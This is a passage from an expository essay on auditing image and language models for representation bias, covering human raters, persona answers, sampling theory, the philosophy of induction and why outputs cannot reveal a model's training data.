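An automatic score tested by Hall and colleagues, Region-CLIPScore, had the same weakness. It measures how closely a picture fits the name of a region, using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were strongly stereotyped, could score two to five points higher than generated pictures of Europe or real photographs. An auditor who ranked image models by this score could therefore reward the most stereotyped one. Replacing human judges with software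 doesn't prevent this error if the software learned its standard from similar material.

The study relied on only a few dozen annotators, 15 to 25 per region. It treated "Africa" as a single category, so a resident of any African country counted as an insider for the whole continent. Insiders even disagreed about real photographs from their own region, for instance over whether an object was a cooking pot. The evidence about which generated pictures outsiders preferred is mostly examples, and a generated picture has no correct answer in the way a real photograph does. Still, the basic finding, that outsiders often accept a stereotype where residents don't, seems to me a plausible description of what the examples have in common.

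In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) showed 540 people in 27 countries pictures of houses, kitchens, weddings and seven other common things, made by the image models DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Participants rated how well each picture reflected the same thing in their own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). Asking about people's own surroundings leaves less room for second-hand ideas.

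| Participants' country | Average rating, no country in the prompt | Average rating, country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| All 27 countries | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When the prompt didn't name a country, only the United States and India scored above 3. An American who saw these pictures could reasonably have thought the models fairly accurate, while a Greek participant who saw pictures from the same prompts would have disagreed. Naming the country raised scores everywhere, but those prompts also asked for a "typical" house or kitchen, so the country's name may not explain all of the improvement.

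Even these ratings seem to reflect realism as well as resemblance. Participants who found the pictures realistic also tended to rate them as closer to their surroundings, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.62 depending on the model and the prompt. When asked, participants agreed that realism had influenced them to a moderate extent. A realistic picture of the wrong kind of kitchen could therefore be rated higher than a less realistic picture of the right kind.

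Basu and colleagues also tried CLIP as a substitute for the participants. It correctly detected that naming a country usually helped, but its choice of the more representative picture in a pair matched people's choice only 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Groups as outsiders describe them

Language models can also reproduce an outsider's view of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suggest in *Large language models that replace human participants* that this happens because text on the web rarely states its author's identity. A blind woman who writes about immigration usually doesn't mention that she is blind, so a model has no way to connect her opinions with blindness. Text that contains the words "a blind person" is often about blind people, and its writer may well be sighted. A model asked to speak as a blind person would then draw on what others have written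 about blindness.

Wang and colleagues tested whether language models told to adopt an identity answer more like members of that group or more like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States. For each of 16 identities, 100 members of the group answered questions as themselves, and 100 people outside it answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two open-source models (Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B and Llama-2-Chat 7B), using the versions available in mid-2023. They compared the models' answers with those of both groups on six measures of similarity.

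The first question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Four models and six measures give 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. For every other identity, this was true in at most half of the comparisons.

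For each identity, two political questions gave 48 comparisons. The models' answers were closer to the outsiders' answers in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. In one answer, GPT-4, speaking as a person with impaired vision, discussed immigration partly in terms of not being able to see "the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person trying to imagine blindness might think of something like this.

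No such effect appeared in the third set of tasks, where participants and models judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote complaints in a positive way. Identity had little effect on anyone's answers in those tasks, so there was little difference between members' and outsiders' answers for the models to miss.

White people have plenty of opportunities to write, so the result for them may look odd. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans seldom mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so other people write most of the text that names it. When the researchers replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of Black participants. This also fits the proposed mechanism, since web pages often carry their author's name. But nobody checked who had written the models' training text, so the mechanism is still a hypothesis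 about D based on outputs.

Some of the human participants also seem to have used a language model to write their answers. One of the researchers checked several sets of 100 answers to the first question for signs of this. None of the women's own answers looked machine-written, but eight of the men's imitations of women did. For non-binary people, two of their own answers and six of the imitations did. Machine-written imitations resemble a model's answers, so they bias the comparison towards the paper's conclusion, particularly on measures based on the single closest human answer. For Millennials and men, more of their own answers than of the imitations looked machine-written, so the bias is in the opposite direction. The numbers are too small to justify dismissing the main results, but the narrower majorities deserve some caution.

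Developers have since replaced all four models. Wang and colleagues expect newer ones to have the same fault as long as they are trained on web text in the same way, but didn't test any models trained differently.

If the mechanism is right, such a persona can be so convincing because a sighted reader who checks whether the "blind person" sounds authentic is comparing their own idea of blindness with a summary of other sighted people's ideas.

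### When observers do add evidence

Observers are most useful for traits that no census records, because the only way to measure them is to ask people. Official figures exist for the number of women in engineering, but not for what Greek kitchens look like or whether a description of living with impaired vision is realistic.

It therefore matters a great deal whom the auditor asks, and about what. Residents and group members have seen many ordinary cases that never reach the media, so they can notice when a picture is too picturesque, but they have no special access to totals. In the survey by Eminente and colleagues, people of color overestimated their own share of the population more often than White respondents did for the neighbourhood and the country, but not for the city or the state. In the YouGov polls, group members were also no better than others at guessing their group's size,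 and often worse. A woman engineer can tell an auditor whether a picture of her job is absurd, but the labour survey is a better source for how many engineers are women.

Hall and colleagues recommend asking both residents and outsiders, because a picture that outsiders accept and residents reject may well be a stereotype. The auditor can check the judges by mixing in real photographs. If residents reject a third of the real photographs from their own region, a rejection rate of a third for generated pictures is not evidence of a fault.

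The number of judges needed depends on the trait. Basu and colleagues had about 20 participants per country. On average, 81% of them chose the same rating for a picture of a flag, but only 41% did for a kitchen. An average over 20 people who disagree that much is imprecise. Some of the disagreement also reflects real differences among kitchens within a country.

A single picture can't reveal a lopsided mix of outputs, so observers also have to see many outputs together. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tested a way to make this practical for the public. Their program generates a large set of portraits for a prompt such as "a doctor", discards those that don't face forward, lines up the eyes and takes the median colour at each point to produce a single blended face. They made 40 of these faces with the image model Stable Diffusion XL, and software classified only six as women.

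In the user study, 291 Americans saw either the 40 blended faces or a table with the share of men and women and the average skin tone for each prompt. They then rated the gender and skin tone the model had given to broad categories of people, such as white-collar workers and criminals. Participants hadn't seen these categories, so they had to generalise from the individual prompts. Both groups reported that the model depicted criminals as darker-skinned and white-collar workers as lighter-skinned, which agreed with the software's measurements. Participants took 56 seconds on average with the faces and 83 with the table.

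In *GLEaN*, Ding and colleagues conclude that the faces communicate bias as effectively as the table. Their study found no clear difference in understanding, but with about 145 people per group and a 1% significance threshold, it would often have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The supplement reports that Republicans were more concerned after seeing the faces than the table (3.90 against 3.02 on a five-point scale). This was one of two significant results among 114 such tests, and about one would be expected by chance.

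A more serious problem is that every participant saw evidence of bias. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reported what they already believed about AI rather than what they observed, and the study can't show how much each contributed to their answers. A third group that saw no results, or saw faces from a model with the opposite skew, would have helped separate the two.

The rating scale also treated an even split between men and women as unbiased. Participants who noticed that nearly all of the model's construction workers were men were right about the outputs, but most real construction workers are men too. To learn whether the model overstated the share of men, they would still need to compare its outputs with a benchmark. A blended face is poorly suited to this comparison because it removes the variation among the outputs. A set with 70% men and a set with 99% men could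 both produce a face that looks male, whereas the table would show the two percentages.

Blending images into a composite is supposed to test viewers' expectations, but Ding and colleagues warn that a composite shown without an explanation may reaffirm a stereotype. For example, a viewer who already imagines felons as dark-skinned may see a dark-skinned face labelled "a felon" and conclude that the model's depiction is accurate.

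## Can a sample be judged without knowing how it was drawn?

A model's training data is a sample of the world that somebody else collected, so judging it raises an older question in statistics and philosophy. If someone has measured a trait in the population, we can compare the sample's contents with that measurement and may find that the sample is wrong about the trait. Researchers disagree about whether the contents alone can ever justify trusting the sample on other traits. Most statisticians think they can't, and look at how the sample was drawn. Some philosophers think we may presume a large sample is typical until we have a reason to doubt it.

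### Why statisticians trust the procedure

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* mailed about ten million ballots to people found mainly through telephone directories and car registrations, and about 2.4 million came back. Only 41% of them favoured Franklin Roosevelt, who then won 61% of the vote. The lists left out many poorer voters, and Roosevelt's opponents were more likely to reply. Neither problem could be detected from the number of ballots, even though it was huge.

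Probability sampling, which Neyman's 1934 paper helped to establish, deals with this by controlling how members of the population are selected. Every member has a known chance of selection above zero, but the chances don't have to be equal. Suppose that a country has 100,000 engineers, 20,000 of them women, and a statistician randomly selects one man in 200 and one woman in 50. The sample then contains 400 men and 400 women, so it is 50% women, while the workforce is 20% women. But each man in the sample stands for 200 men and each woman for 50 women, which gives the correct totals of 80,000 men and 20,000 women. Someone who saw only the 800 engineers, without the selection chances, couldn't work out that 20% of the workforce are women.

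A random draw can still differ from the population by chance, but a statistician can calculate how often it will differ badly. The calculation applies to every trait, including those nobody thought to check.

The main alternative in Neyman's day was purposive selection, in which statisticians picked a sample because it matched the population on traits they already knew. This works well if those traits are closely related to the one being studied. For example, people with left arms of average length will have right arms of about average length, but most traits are less closely related than that. The Italian statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani selected 29 of Italy's 214 districts from the 1921 census so that their averages on seven traits were close to the national ones. The districts often matched the country poorly on other traits, and Neyman used the case to argue against the method.

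### How a slight preference becomes a large error

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows how far a sample's average will be from the truth:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the trait. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between a person's value on the trait and whether that person is in the sample. Meng called it the data defect correlation. With random sampling, it is zero on average.

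The identity follows from the definition of a correlation. Let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 for people with the trait and 0 for those without it. The mean of R is f, and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The covariance of R and Y is the mean of R × Y minus the product of their means, which equals f × (sample mean − population mean). It also equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, because a covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the formula. No step assumes anything about how the sample came about.

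Suppose that half of a population has some trait (σ = 0.5), the sample includes one person in a thousand (f = 0.001) and ρ is 0.005. The error is 0.005 × √(0.999/0.001) × 0.5 = 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, so about 58% of the sample has the trait instead of 50%. In a population of 100 million, this sample would contain 100,000 people, and the usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.3 points. A random sample of only (0.5/0.079)² = 40 people would have a typical error of 7.9 points.

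In this example, a correlation of 0.005 reflects a fairly strong preference for people with the trait. The sample includes 1.16 of every thousand people with the trait and 0.84 of every thousand without it, so people with the trait are 38% more likely to be included. The correlation is tiny mainly because the sample includes so little of the population.

Collecting more data may not reduce the error. In the formula, the error shrinks as f grows if ρ stays the same. But if people with the trait remain 38% more likely to be included, ρ grows along with f and the sample stays at 58%.

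Correlations of about this size occur in real polls. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives a figure of about −0.005 for voting for Donald Trump in 2016 survey data, so his voters were slightly less likely to be in the data. The data covered 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, but estimated his share of the vote no more accurately than a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar figure for 2024, about −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after correcting for who actually voted. In a sample-matched poll, the pollster chooses respondents to resemble the population on a list of traits, but matching on those traits did not remove the correlation.

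Nobody can calculate ρ from a sample alone, because the calculation requires the population mean, which the sample is being used to estimate.

### Two very large vaccine surveys

Statisticians can rarely measure ρ, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a count of first doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with this count.

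| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 4 points |

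Even if the CDC's count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate was at least 14 points too high and Household Pulse's at least 11. In April the Facebook survey's estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's confidence intervals included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined missed the CDC figure. Axios–Ipsos seems to have done better because of how it recruited people, which included giving tablets and internet access to panel members who had no connection at home. When the researchers weighted one of its waves only by age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did, it overestimated vaccination by 2 percentage points, compared with 11 for Facebook. A smaller survey was also more accurate in India, where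 *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with about 25,000 responses and 14% in one with about 2,700.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework doesn't account for survey errors other than sampling bias, such as people misreading a question or giving a false answer. Bradley and colleagues accept that their ρ also includes the effects of such errors, which makes it a general index of data quality and no longer strictly a correlation. The reply also argues that ρ can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. That is fair in general, but both of these surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Their estimates were too high whatever the cause, but how much of the error came from who answered is less certain.

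### Samples that pass every check

Household Pulse also shows that a sample can match the population on known traits and still misrepresent it on others. In one wave in March 2021, only 14% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. After weighting, the survey's figure was also 39%, and its racial mix was close to the population's. Soon afterwards, its estimate of the vaccination rate was off by 14 points, an error that checking race and education would not have revealed.

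Bradley and colleagues suspect that people in rural areas and supporters of one party were less likely to answer the survey and also less likely to get vaccinated. Household Pulse was not weighted by rural residence or party, and as a government survey it could not include a question about party.

A sample can also match the population on two traits separately but not on their combination. Suppose 1,000 engineers include 200 women and 200 people under 30, and the two traits are unrelated, so 40 of the engineers are women under 30. A set of 200 women under 30 and 800 older men has the right shares of women and of people under 30. But every engineer under 30 in the set is a woman, when the true share is 20%, and the set contains no older women.

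Checking combinations of traits quickly becomes impractical. Twenty yes-or-no traits have just over a million combinations (2²⁰), more than the number of people in most samples. Even a perfect match on all of them would leave a twenty-first trait unchecked.

A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. If a supposedly random sample is far off on one trait, something went wrong in the selection, and all its other figures become doubtful. A passed check supports only the traits closely related to the one checked. The statistician Margaret Hogg, whom Chasalow and Levy cite, argued that only a random sample lets us infer from the traits we have tested to those we can't test.

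### The case for presuming that a sample is typical

The philosopher Donald Williams took a more generous view of samples in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove developed it in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). They wanted to answer David Hume's doubt that we can ever justify inferences from what we have observed to what we haven't. Their argument starts from arithmetic about all possible samples.

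In the earlier example, 20% of the 100,000 engineers are women. The number of possible sets of 1,000 engineers has more than 2,400 digits. The share of women varies between these sets with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 1.3 points, so about 98% of the sets contain between 17% and 23% women. Whatever the population, the share varies most when the true share is 50%, and even then more than 99.8% of sets of 1,000 are within five points of it, however large the population is.

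The argument then runs as follows:

1. Most possible samples of 1,000 closely match their population.
2. This is a sample of 1,000.
3. Therefore this sample probably matches its population.

If the sample is 20% women, the population is probably about 20% women too, because a population matches any sample that matches it. The argument treats drawing a matching sample like drawing a red ball from a barrel in which 99 of the 100 balls are red. Someone who takes out one ball should expect it to be red, even if they haven't proved that they chose it at random.

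Critics have objected since the 1940s that the count of possible samples is irrelevant unless each one is equally likely to be drawn. In a 1987 review of Stove's book, Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many ravens are white but live in remote places where people rarely see them. Nearly everyone's sample would then contain too many black ravens, although most possible samples would not.

Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend Williams and Stove against this objection. They argue that we need only have no reason to think a sample is biased, and don't need to know that it is unbiased. To know that it matched the population, we would have to know the population already. There might be white ravens in the mountains, but the word "probably" allows for that kind of bad luck. If a dog picks the ball from the barrel, we should still expect a red one,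 unless we have reason to suspect that somebody trained the dog to avoid red.

Campbell and Franklin's final argument is that their critics rely on the same reasoning. Someone with a random sample also argues that most samples of this kind match the population, so this one probably does too. The two arguments have the same form, but random selection makes every possible sample equally likely to be drawn, so the proportion that match the population also predicts how often the method will fail. The proportion doesn't predict this for a sample of unknown origin. Campbell and Franklin would reply that by "probably" they mean how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, which need not be a success rate.

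Deciding which samples to count is a further difficulty. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes an urn with 999 white balls in one compartment and a single black ball in another. Someone who knows they are reaching into the black ball's compartment should not expect a white ball, even though nearly all the balls in the urn are white, because the relevant group is the contents of that compartment.

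The same essay gives Stove's figure that at least 99% of all possible samples of 250,000 are within one percentage point of the population. But the Delphi–Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses a week and was off by 17 percentage points. It could only draw samples of Facebook users who chose to answer a health survey, and most of those samples may be unrepresentative.

The natural rule is to use the narrowest group for which we have figures. Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, shows that this rule conflicts with standard probability theory. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds get a cough within a year, but 97% of those with tuberculosis do. For a 21-year-old whose tuberculosis status is unknown, the rule gives 17%. It gives 97% if he has the disease and 17% if he doesn't, because there is no separate figure for people without the disease. The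 first number should be the average of the other two, weighted by his chance of having tuberculosis, but it equals that average only if the chance is zero. Williamson responds by defending a non-standard theory of probability.

### From most samples to this one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Patrick Maher agrees that we don't need to know that a sample is random. But he and Ian Hacking reject the inference from "samples usually match their populations" to "this sample, with these contents, probably matches its population".

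An invented case shows the difference. Women are 20% of engineers in 9,999 countries and 25% in one other. Someone picks a country at random, then randomly selects 1,000 of its engineers, and 250 of them are women. This sample probably doesn't match its population, even though only about one sample in 10,000 misses the true share by five points or more. There are so many ordinary countries that the sample is about six times more likely to have come from one of them than from the unusual country.

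On this view, the correct method is Bayes' rule, which combines the sample with how likely each possible population was beforehand. Williams and Stove had hoped to avoid such a starting assumption. Campbell and Franklin deny needing one. They treat the set of all possible samples as a barrel from which we draw one sample, as we would draw one ball. They also stress that a probability is always relative to the evidence, so someone who knows about the 9,999 countries should reach a different conclusion from someone who doesn't.

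That reply works for the invented case, but it doesn't explain why a person with no information about countries should trust the match after seeing the 250 women. A Bayesian who started by treating every possible share as equally likely would put the probability that the next engineer is a woman at 251/1,002, or about 25%. This is nearly the same as Williams's answer, but it depends on the starting assumption. The dispute therefore makes little practical difference when the sample is 1,000 people drawn at random and there is no strong prior information. A biased selection method can cause a much larger error, and neither calculation corrects for it.

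### Reweighting a sample that nobody drew at random

Pollsters often have to use samples they know are skewed. They can divide people into groups by measured traits, then weight the groups to match their shares of the population. This removes the bias if selection depends only on those traits, because the people sampled from each group then resemble the rest of that group.

Suppose half of all engineers are under 40, and women are 30% of the younger half and 10% of the older half, so 20% overall. A sample in which 80% of the engineers are under 40 would contain 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% women. Weighting the sample so that each age group counts for half gives the correct 20%.

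If women in both age groups are also half as likely as men to enter the sample, which is still 80% under 40, they make up about 17.6% of its younger engineers, 5.3% of its older ones and 15% overall. The two biases partly cancel out, so correcting only for age lowers the estimate to 11.5%, further from the truth, and no one could tell this from the sample alone.

The method can work well when the measured traits are the right ones. In *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015), Wei Wang, David Rothschild and two colleagues used polls of nearly 350,000 people on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of respondents but only 47% of voters. The researchers divided voters into 176,256 types by state, sex, race, age, education, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Many types had few or no respondents, so they used a statistical model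 to estimate those types' support for the candidates from similar types. They then weighted every type by its share of the electorate, and their estimates were close to those of leading analysts who used conventional polls.

Party and past vote probably made much of the difference, since they predict a person's next vote well. The *Literary Digest* had asked its respondents how they voted in 1932, and Sharon Lohr and Michael Brick showed in 2017 that weighting by those answers would have made Roosevelt the predicted winner. Household Pulse had no trait that predicted vaccination as well.

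Pollsters can also weight a survey to the benchmark itself. Since June 2021 one US panel, AP–NORC, has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the CDC's vaccination count, so they match the count by design. That match is no evidence about the surveys' other results. Similarly, if developers have tuned an image model to draw the correct share of engineers as women, that share is poor evidence that the engineers' ages are right.

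### Data gathered from the web

Engineers' chances of appearing in photographs online are unknown, so under probability sampling a web collection has no margin of error as a description of engineers, however large it is. Suppose women are 20% of engineers, and the average woman engineer appears in the collection a little less than half as often as the average man. Women will then be about 10% of the engineers pictured, whether the collection has a thousand pictures or a billion.

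Campbell and Franklin's view is more permissive in general, but it leads to much the same result here. Indurkhya (1990) argued in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction* that Stove's proof relies on an unstated assumption of randomness. In one of his examples, a person in a sealed room containing a million black and white balls passes balls out through a slot one at a time. Campbell and Franklin agree that if 95% of 3,000 balls passed out are black, an observer outside should hesitate to infer that about 95% of those in the room are. The person inside may have reasons for choosing certain balls, or may be passing out the nearest ones, which could all have come from the same bag.

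The age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found in online images shows that web data gives at least as much cause for suspicion. Campbell and Franklin say that even a vague reason for suspicion should lower our confidence. They consider known differences between groups of people reason enough to sample opinions on music with care, but see no such need when measuring the specific gravity of a new substance. The presumption may therefore hold for traits that photographers and editors have no reason to care about, such as which hand an engineer writes with, but it fails for gender, age, clothing and the condition of the building in the background.

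To reweight the training examples, developers would need to know the traits that affected each one's selection and how common those traits are in the population. Captions seldom record a person's age or when and where a photograph was taken. Counting pictures also differs from counting people, because one famous engineer may appear in thousands of pictures while most engineers appear in none. An outsider who has only the model's outputs can't reweight the examples.

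Developers can better account for the stages of selection they control. If they record how often their filters remove each kind of picture, they can give more weight to similar pictures that remain, if any do. They have no such records of people's earlier choices about which photographs to take and post.

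## Can different training data produce the same outputs?

Different training data can produce the same outputs, because outputs depend on developers' choices as well as on the data. Developers may remove some examples, count others more heavily, choose settings that favour common results, tune the model after its first training or add words to users' requests. Someone who knows only that 20% of the engineers a model draws are women therefore can't tell what share of the engineers in its training data were women.

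Statisticians call this an identification problem. Observations identify a quantity if each possible value would lead to different observations. If two values would lead to the same observations, collecting more observations can't distinguish them. Even a perfect measurement of Q would not determine D.

### Five histories, two results

Suppose that women are 20% of a country's engineers and 20% of the engineers a model draws. At least three histories could lead to this match:

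- Women were 20% of the engineers in the training data, and the model copied that share.
- Women were a third of the engineers in the training data, and the model squared the odds, as settings that favour common results can make it do. One woman for every two men is odds of 1 to 2. Squared, these become 1 to 4, which is 20% women.
- Women were 5% of the engineers in the training data, and the company's software added the word "woman" to about 16% of requests before the model received them. Those requests all produced women, and so did 5% of the other 84%, which makes about 20% in total.

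All three models would get a perfect score in an audit against labour statistics, although only the first learned from data with the right share of women.

A mismatch is just as ambiguous. If 10% of the engineers a model draws are women, the model may have copied training data in which 10% of engineers were women. Or the share in the data may have been 25%, and the model squared the odds from 1:3 to 1:9, which is 10%.

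As before, the gap between outputs and population is the data's departure from the population plus the model's departure from its data:

Q − P = (D − P) + (Q − D)

In percentage points, the five histories split as follows:

| Women in the training data (D) | What happened next | D − P | Q − D | Q − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | The model copied the share | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33% | The model squared the odds | +13 | −13 | 0 |
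| 5% | Software added "woman" to 16% of requests | −15 | +15 | 0 |
| 10% | The model copied the share | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 25% | The model squared the odds | +5 | −15 | −10 |

An auditor with a benchmark can measure only the last column. The data has too few women in one of the bottom two rows and too many in the other, so the auditor can't determine even the direction of the sampling bias.

The right way to fix the model depends on whether it copies its data or squares the odds. If it copies its data, raising the share of women in the data from 10% to 20% would solve the problem. If it squares the odds, the data is already 25% women, and lowering that to 20% to match the workforce would make the odds in the outputs 1 to 16, reducing the share of women from 10% to about 6%. To get 20% in the outputs, the developers would need to raise the share in the data to 33%.

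Almost any training data can produce a given mix of outputs if software can add words to requests. To get 10% women in the pictures, the software would add "woman" to about 8% of requests if the data had 2% women, or "man" to 80% if the data had 50%. It would be strange for a company to do the second, but the share of women in the pictures can't rule it out.

An auditor who can narrow down what happened after data collection can also narrow down D. For example, if the model only raised the odds to a power between 1 and 2, a Q of 10% means that D was between 10% and 25%. Economists call this partial identification. The range is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, which would be false if someone had added even one word to the requests.

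### Corrections that leave the data alone

The third history resembles a change that OpenAI announced on 18 July 2022 to DALL·E 2, its image model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, a new technique would make pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied "at the system level" when a request described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". In internal evaluations, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

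That figure is hard to interpret without a starting point. If it compares percentages, at most about 8% of users could have said so before the change, but the percentage afterward could be anything up to 100%. It also measures users' impressions rather than how closely the outputs match the world's population.

The announcement didn't explain the technique. Offert and Phan (2022) point out in *A Sign That Spells* that a user comparing pictures from before and after could only assume that OpenAI had greatly improved how it sampled from the model, or had changed what the model had learned. Both guesses were wrong. On the day of the announcement, the Twitter user Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished request "a sign that spells". Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" or "Asian", and he concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some requests.

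An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that when a request described a generic person, DALL-E 2 added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population" (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts*, 2022).

A simple formula shows how this hides the training data. Suppose the software changes a share w of requests and asks for a woman in a share s of those, and the model follows the added words but otherwise copies its data. Then

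Q = w × s + (1 − w) × D

If the software changes every request (w = 1), Q does not depend on D. With s at one half, 50% of the engineers will be women whether the training data had 5% or 45%. If the software changes only half of the requests, Q is 27.5% or 47.5% for those two values of D, so the outputs still depend on the data. To calculate D from Q, though, an outsider would have to know w. The spokesperson's description suggests that s was about one half for gender, but OpenAI's announcement did not include a figure for w.

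Developers can also change the outputs by giving some training examples more weight. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one trained on the full image collection and the other on the same collection with violent and sexual images filtered out. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version produced more images of men than women, and the second produced almost only men. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" only 6% less frequent, perhaps because the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often.

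OpenAI then trained the second version further on the same filtered pictures, but gave more weight to those that resembled what the filter had removed. On the examples where the filter had caused problems, its outputs moved much closer to those of the first version. Changing the weights had produced a different output distribution from the same pictures. In the engineer example, if women are 10% of the training pictures and each picture of a woman counts 2.25 times, 20% of the engineers drawn by a model that copies the weighted data will be women. Someone who inspected the pictures but didn't know the weights would expect 10%.

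In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after a correction went too far. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which suits a request for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning didn't allow for requests where a range made no sense, so some historical pictures were wrong.

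Anyone who inferred the training data from those pictures would have had to suppose that Google had collected many historical pictures with the wrong people in them. Google's explanation is far more plausible, even though it is the company's account of its own mistake. In it, Google doesn't say whether the tuning changed the model, the requests or both, and doesn't mention the training data.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrites users' requests before the image model receives them. In an early trial, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to ask for more diverse people. It warned that the resulting mix might not match the population of any particular culture or region. The correction also seems to have depended on small details of wording. Brookings, in *Rendering misrepresentation*, reported that the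 words "a group of" in a request seemed to make the rewritten version ask for diversity, but a request for "rich people" without those words did not.

Later tests of the same model gave the opposite result on gender. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that men were 86% of the people in DALL·E 3's single-person pictures and 79% in single-person pictures from its successor, 4o image generation. The early trial used real users' requests, while these tests used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and OpenAI had changed the prompt rewriting in between. Neither result is a good guide to how many women were in DALL·E 3's training pictures.

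To reduce the remaining skew, OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples in post-training, which would change the outputs without changing the original training data. It also tested for the kind of mistakes Gemini had made, using prompts such as "the founding fathers". The people in the pictures had the expected attributes 97% of the time, up from 92% for DALL·E 3.

Experiments on models that researchers can run themselves isolate the effect of hidden instructions. Many recent image generators pass each request through a language model, which interprets or expands it according to a standing instruction called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) had the language model identify stereotypes that might affect the picture and then write a new instruction for each request, leaving the image generator unchanged. On a scale from 0 (an even mix of genders)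 to 1 (the most uneven), gender imbalance fell from 0.925 to 0.816 for Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 for SANA1.5.

Not every change to the instruction helped. Removing it changed the gender scores by only about 0.01, in opposite directions for the two models. On simple occupation prompts, a fixed instruction to be fair made both models' overall bias scores slightly worse. An auditor who measured Q under each of these instructions would get different values even though the training data was the same.

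### An inference about who wrote the training text

Researchers have tried to learn about a language model's data from its answers to opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each answer with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. Their closeness score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they are as far apart as possible. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that answers "not at all".

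The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that this might be because the models had all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitated "similar pools of human writers". The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, which roughly matched OpenAI's description of the workers who rated its models' answers. In both cases, the researchers reasoned from a model's outputs to the people behind its training.

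Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested the method on 43 models with 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a large US census survey. The questions ask for facts such as a person's sex, whether they have health insurance and whether they gave birth in the past year. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

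The order and labels of the answers strongly affected the models' responses. Small models in particular tended to give the answer labeled A. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent mostly women instead of mostly men. To cancel this effect, the researchers repeated each question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results.

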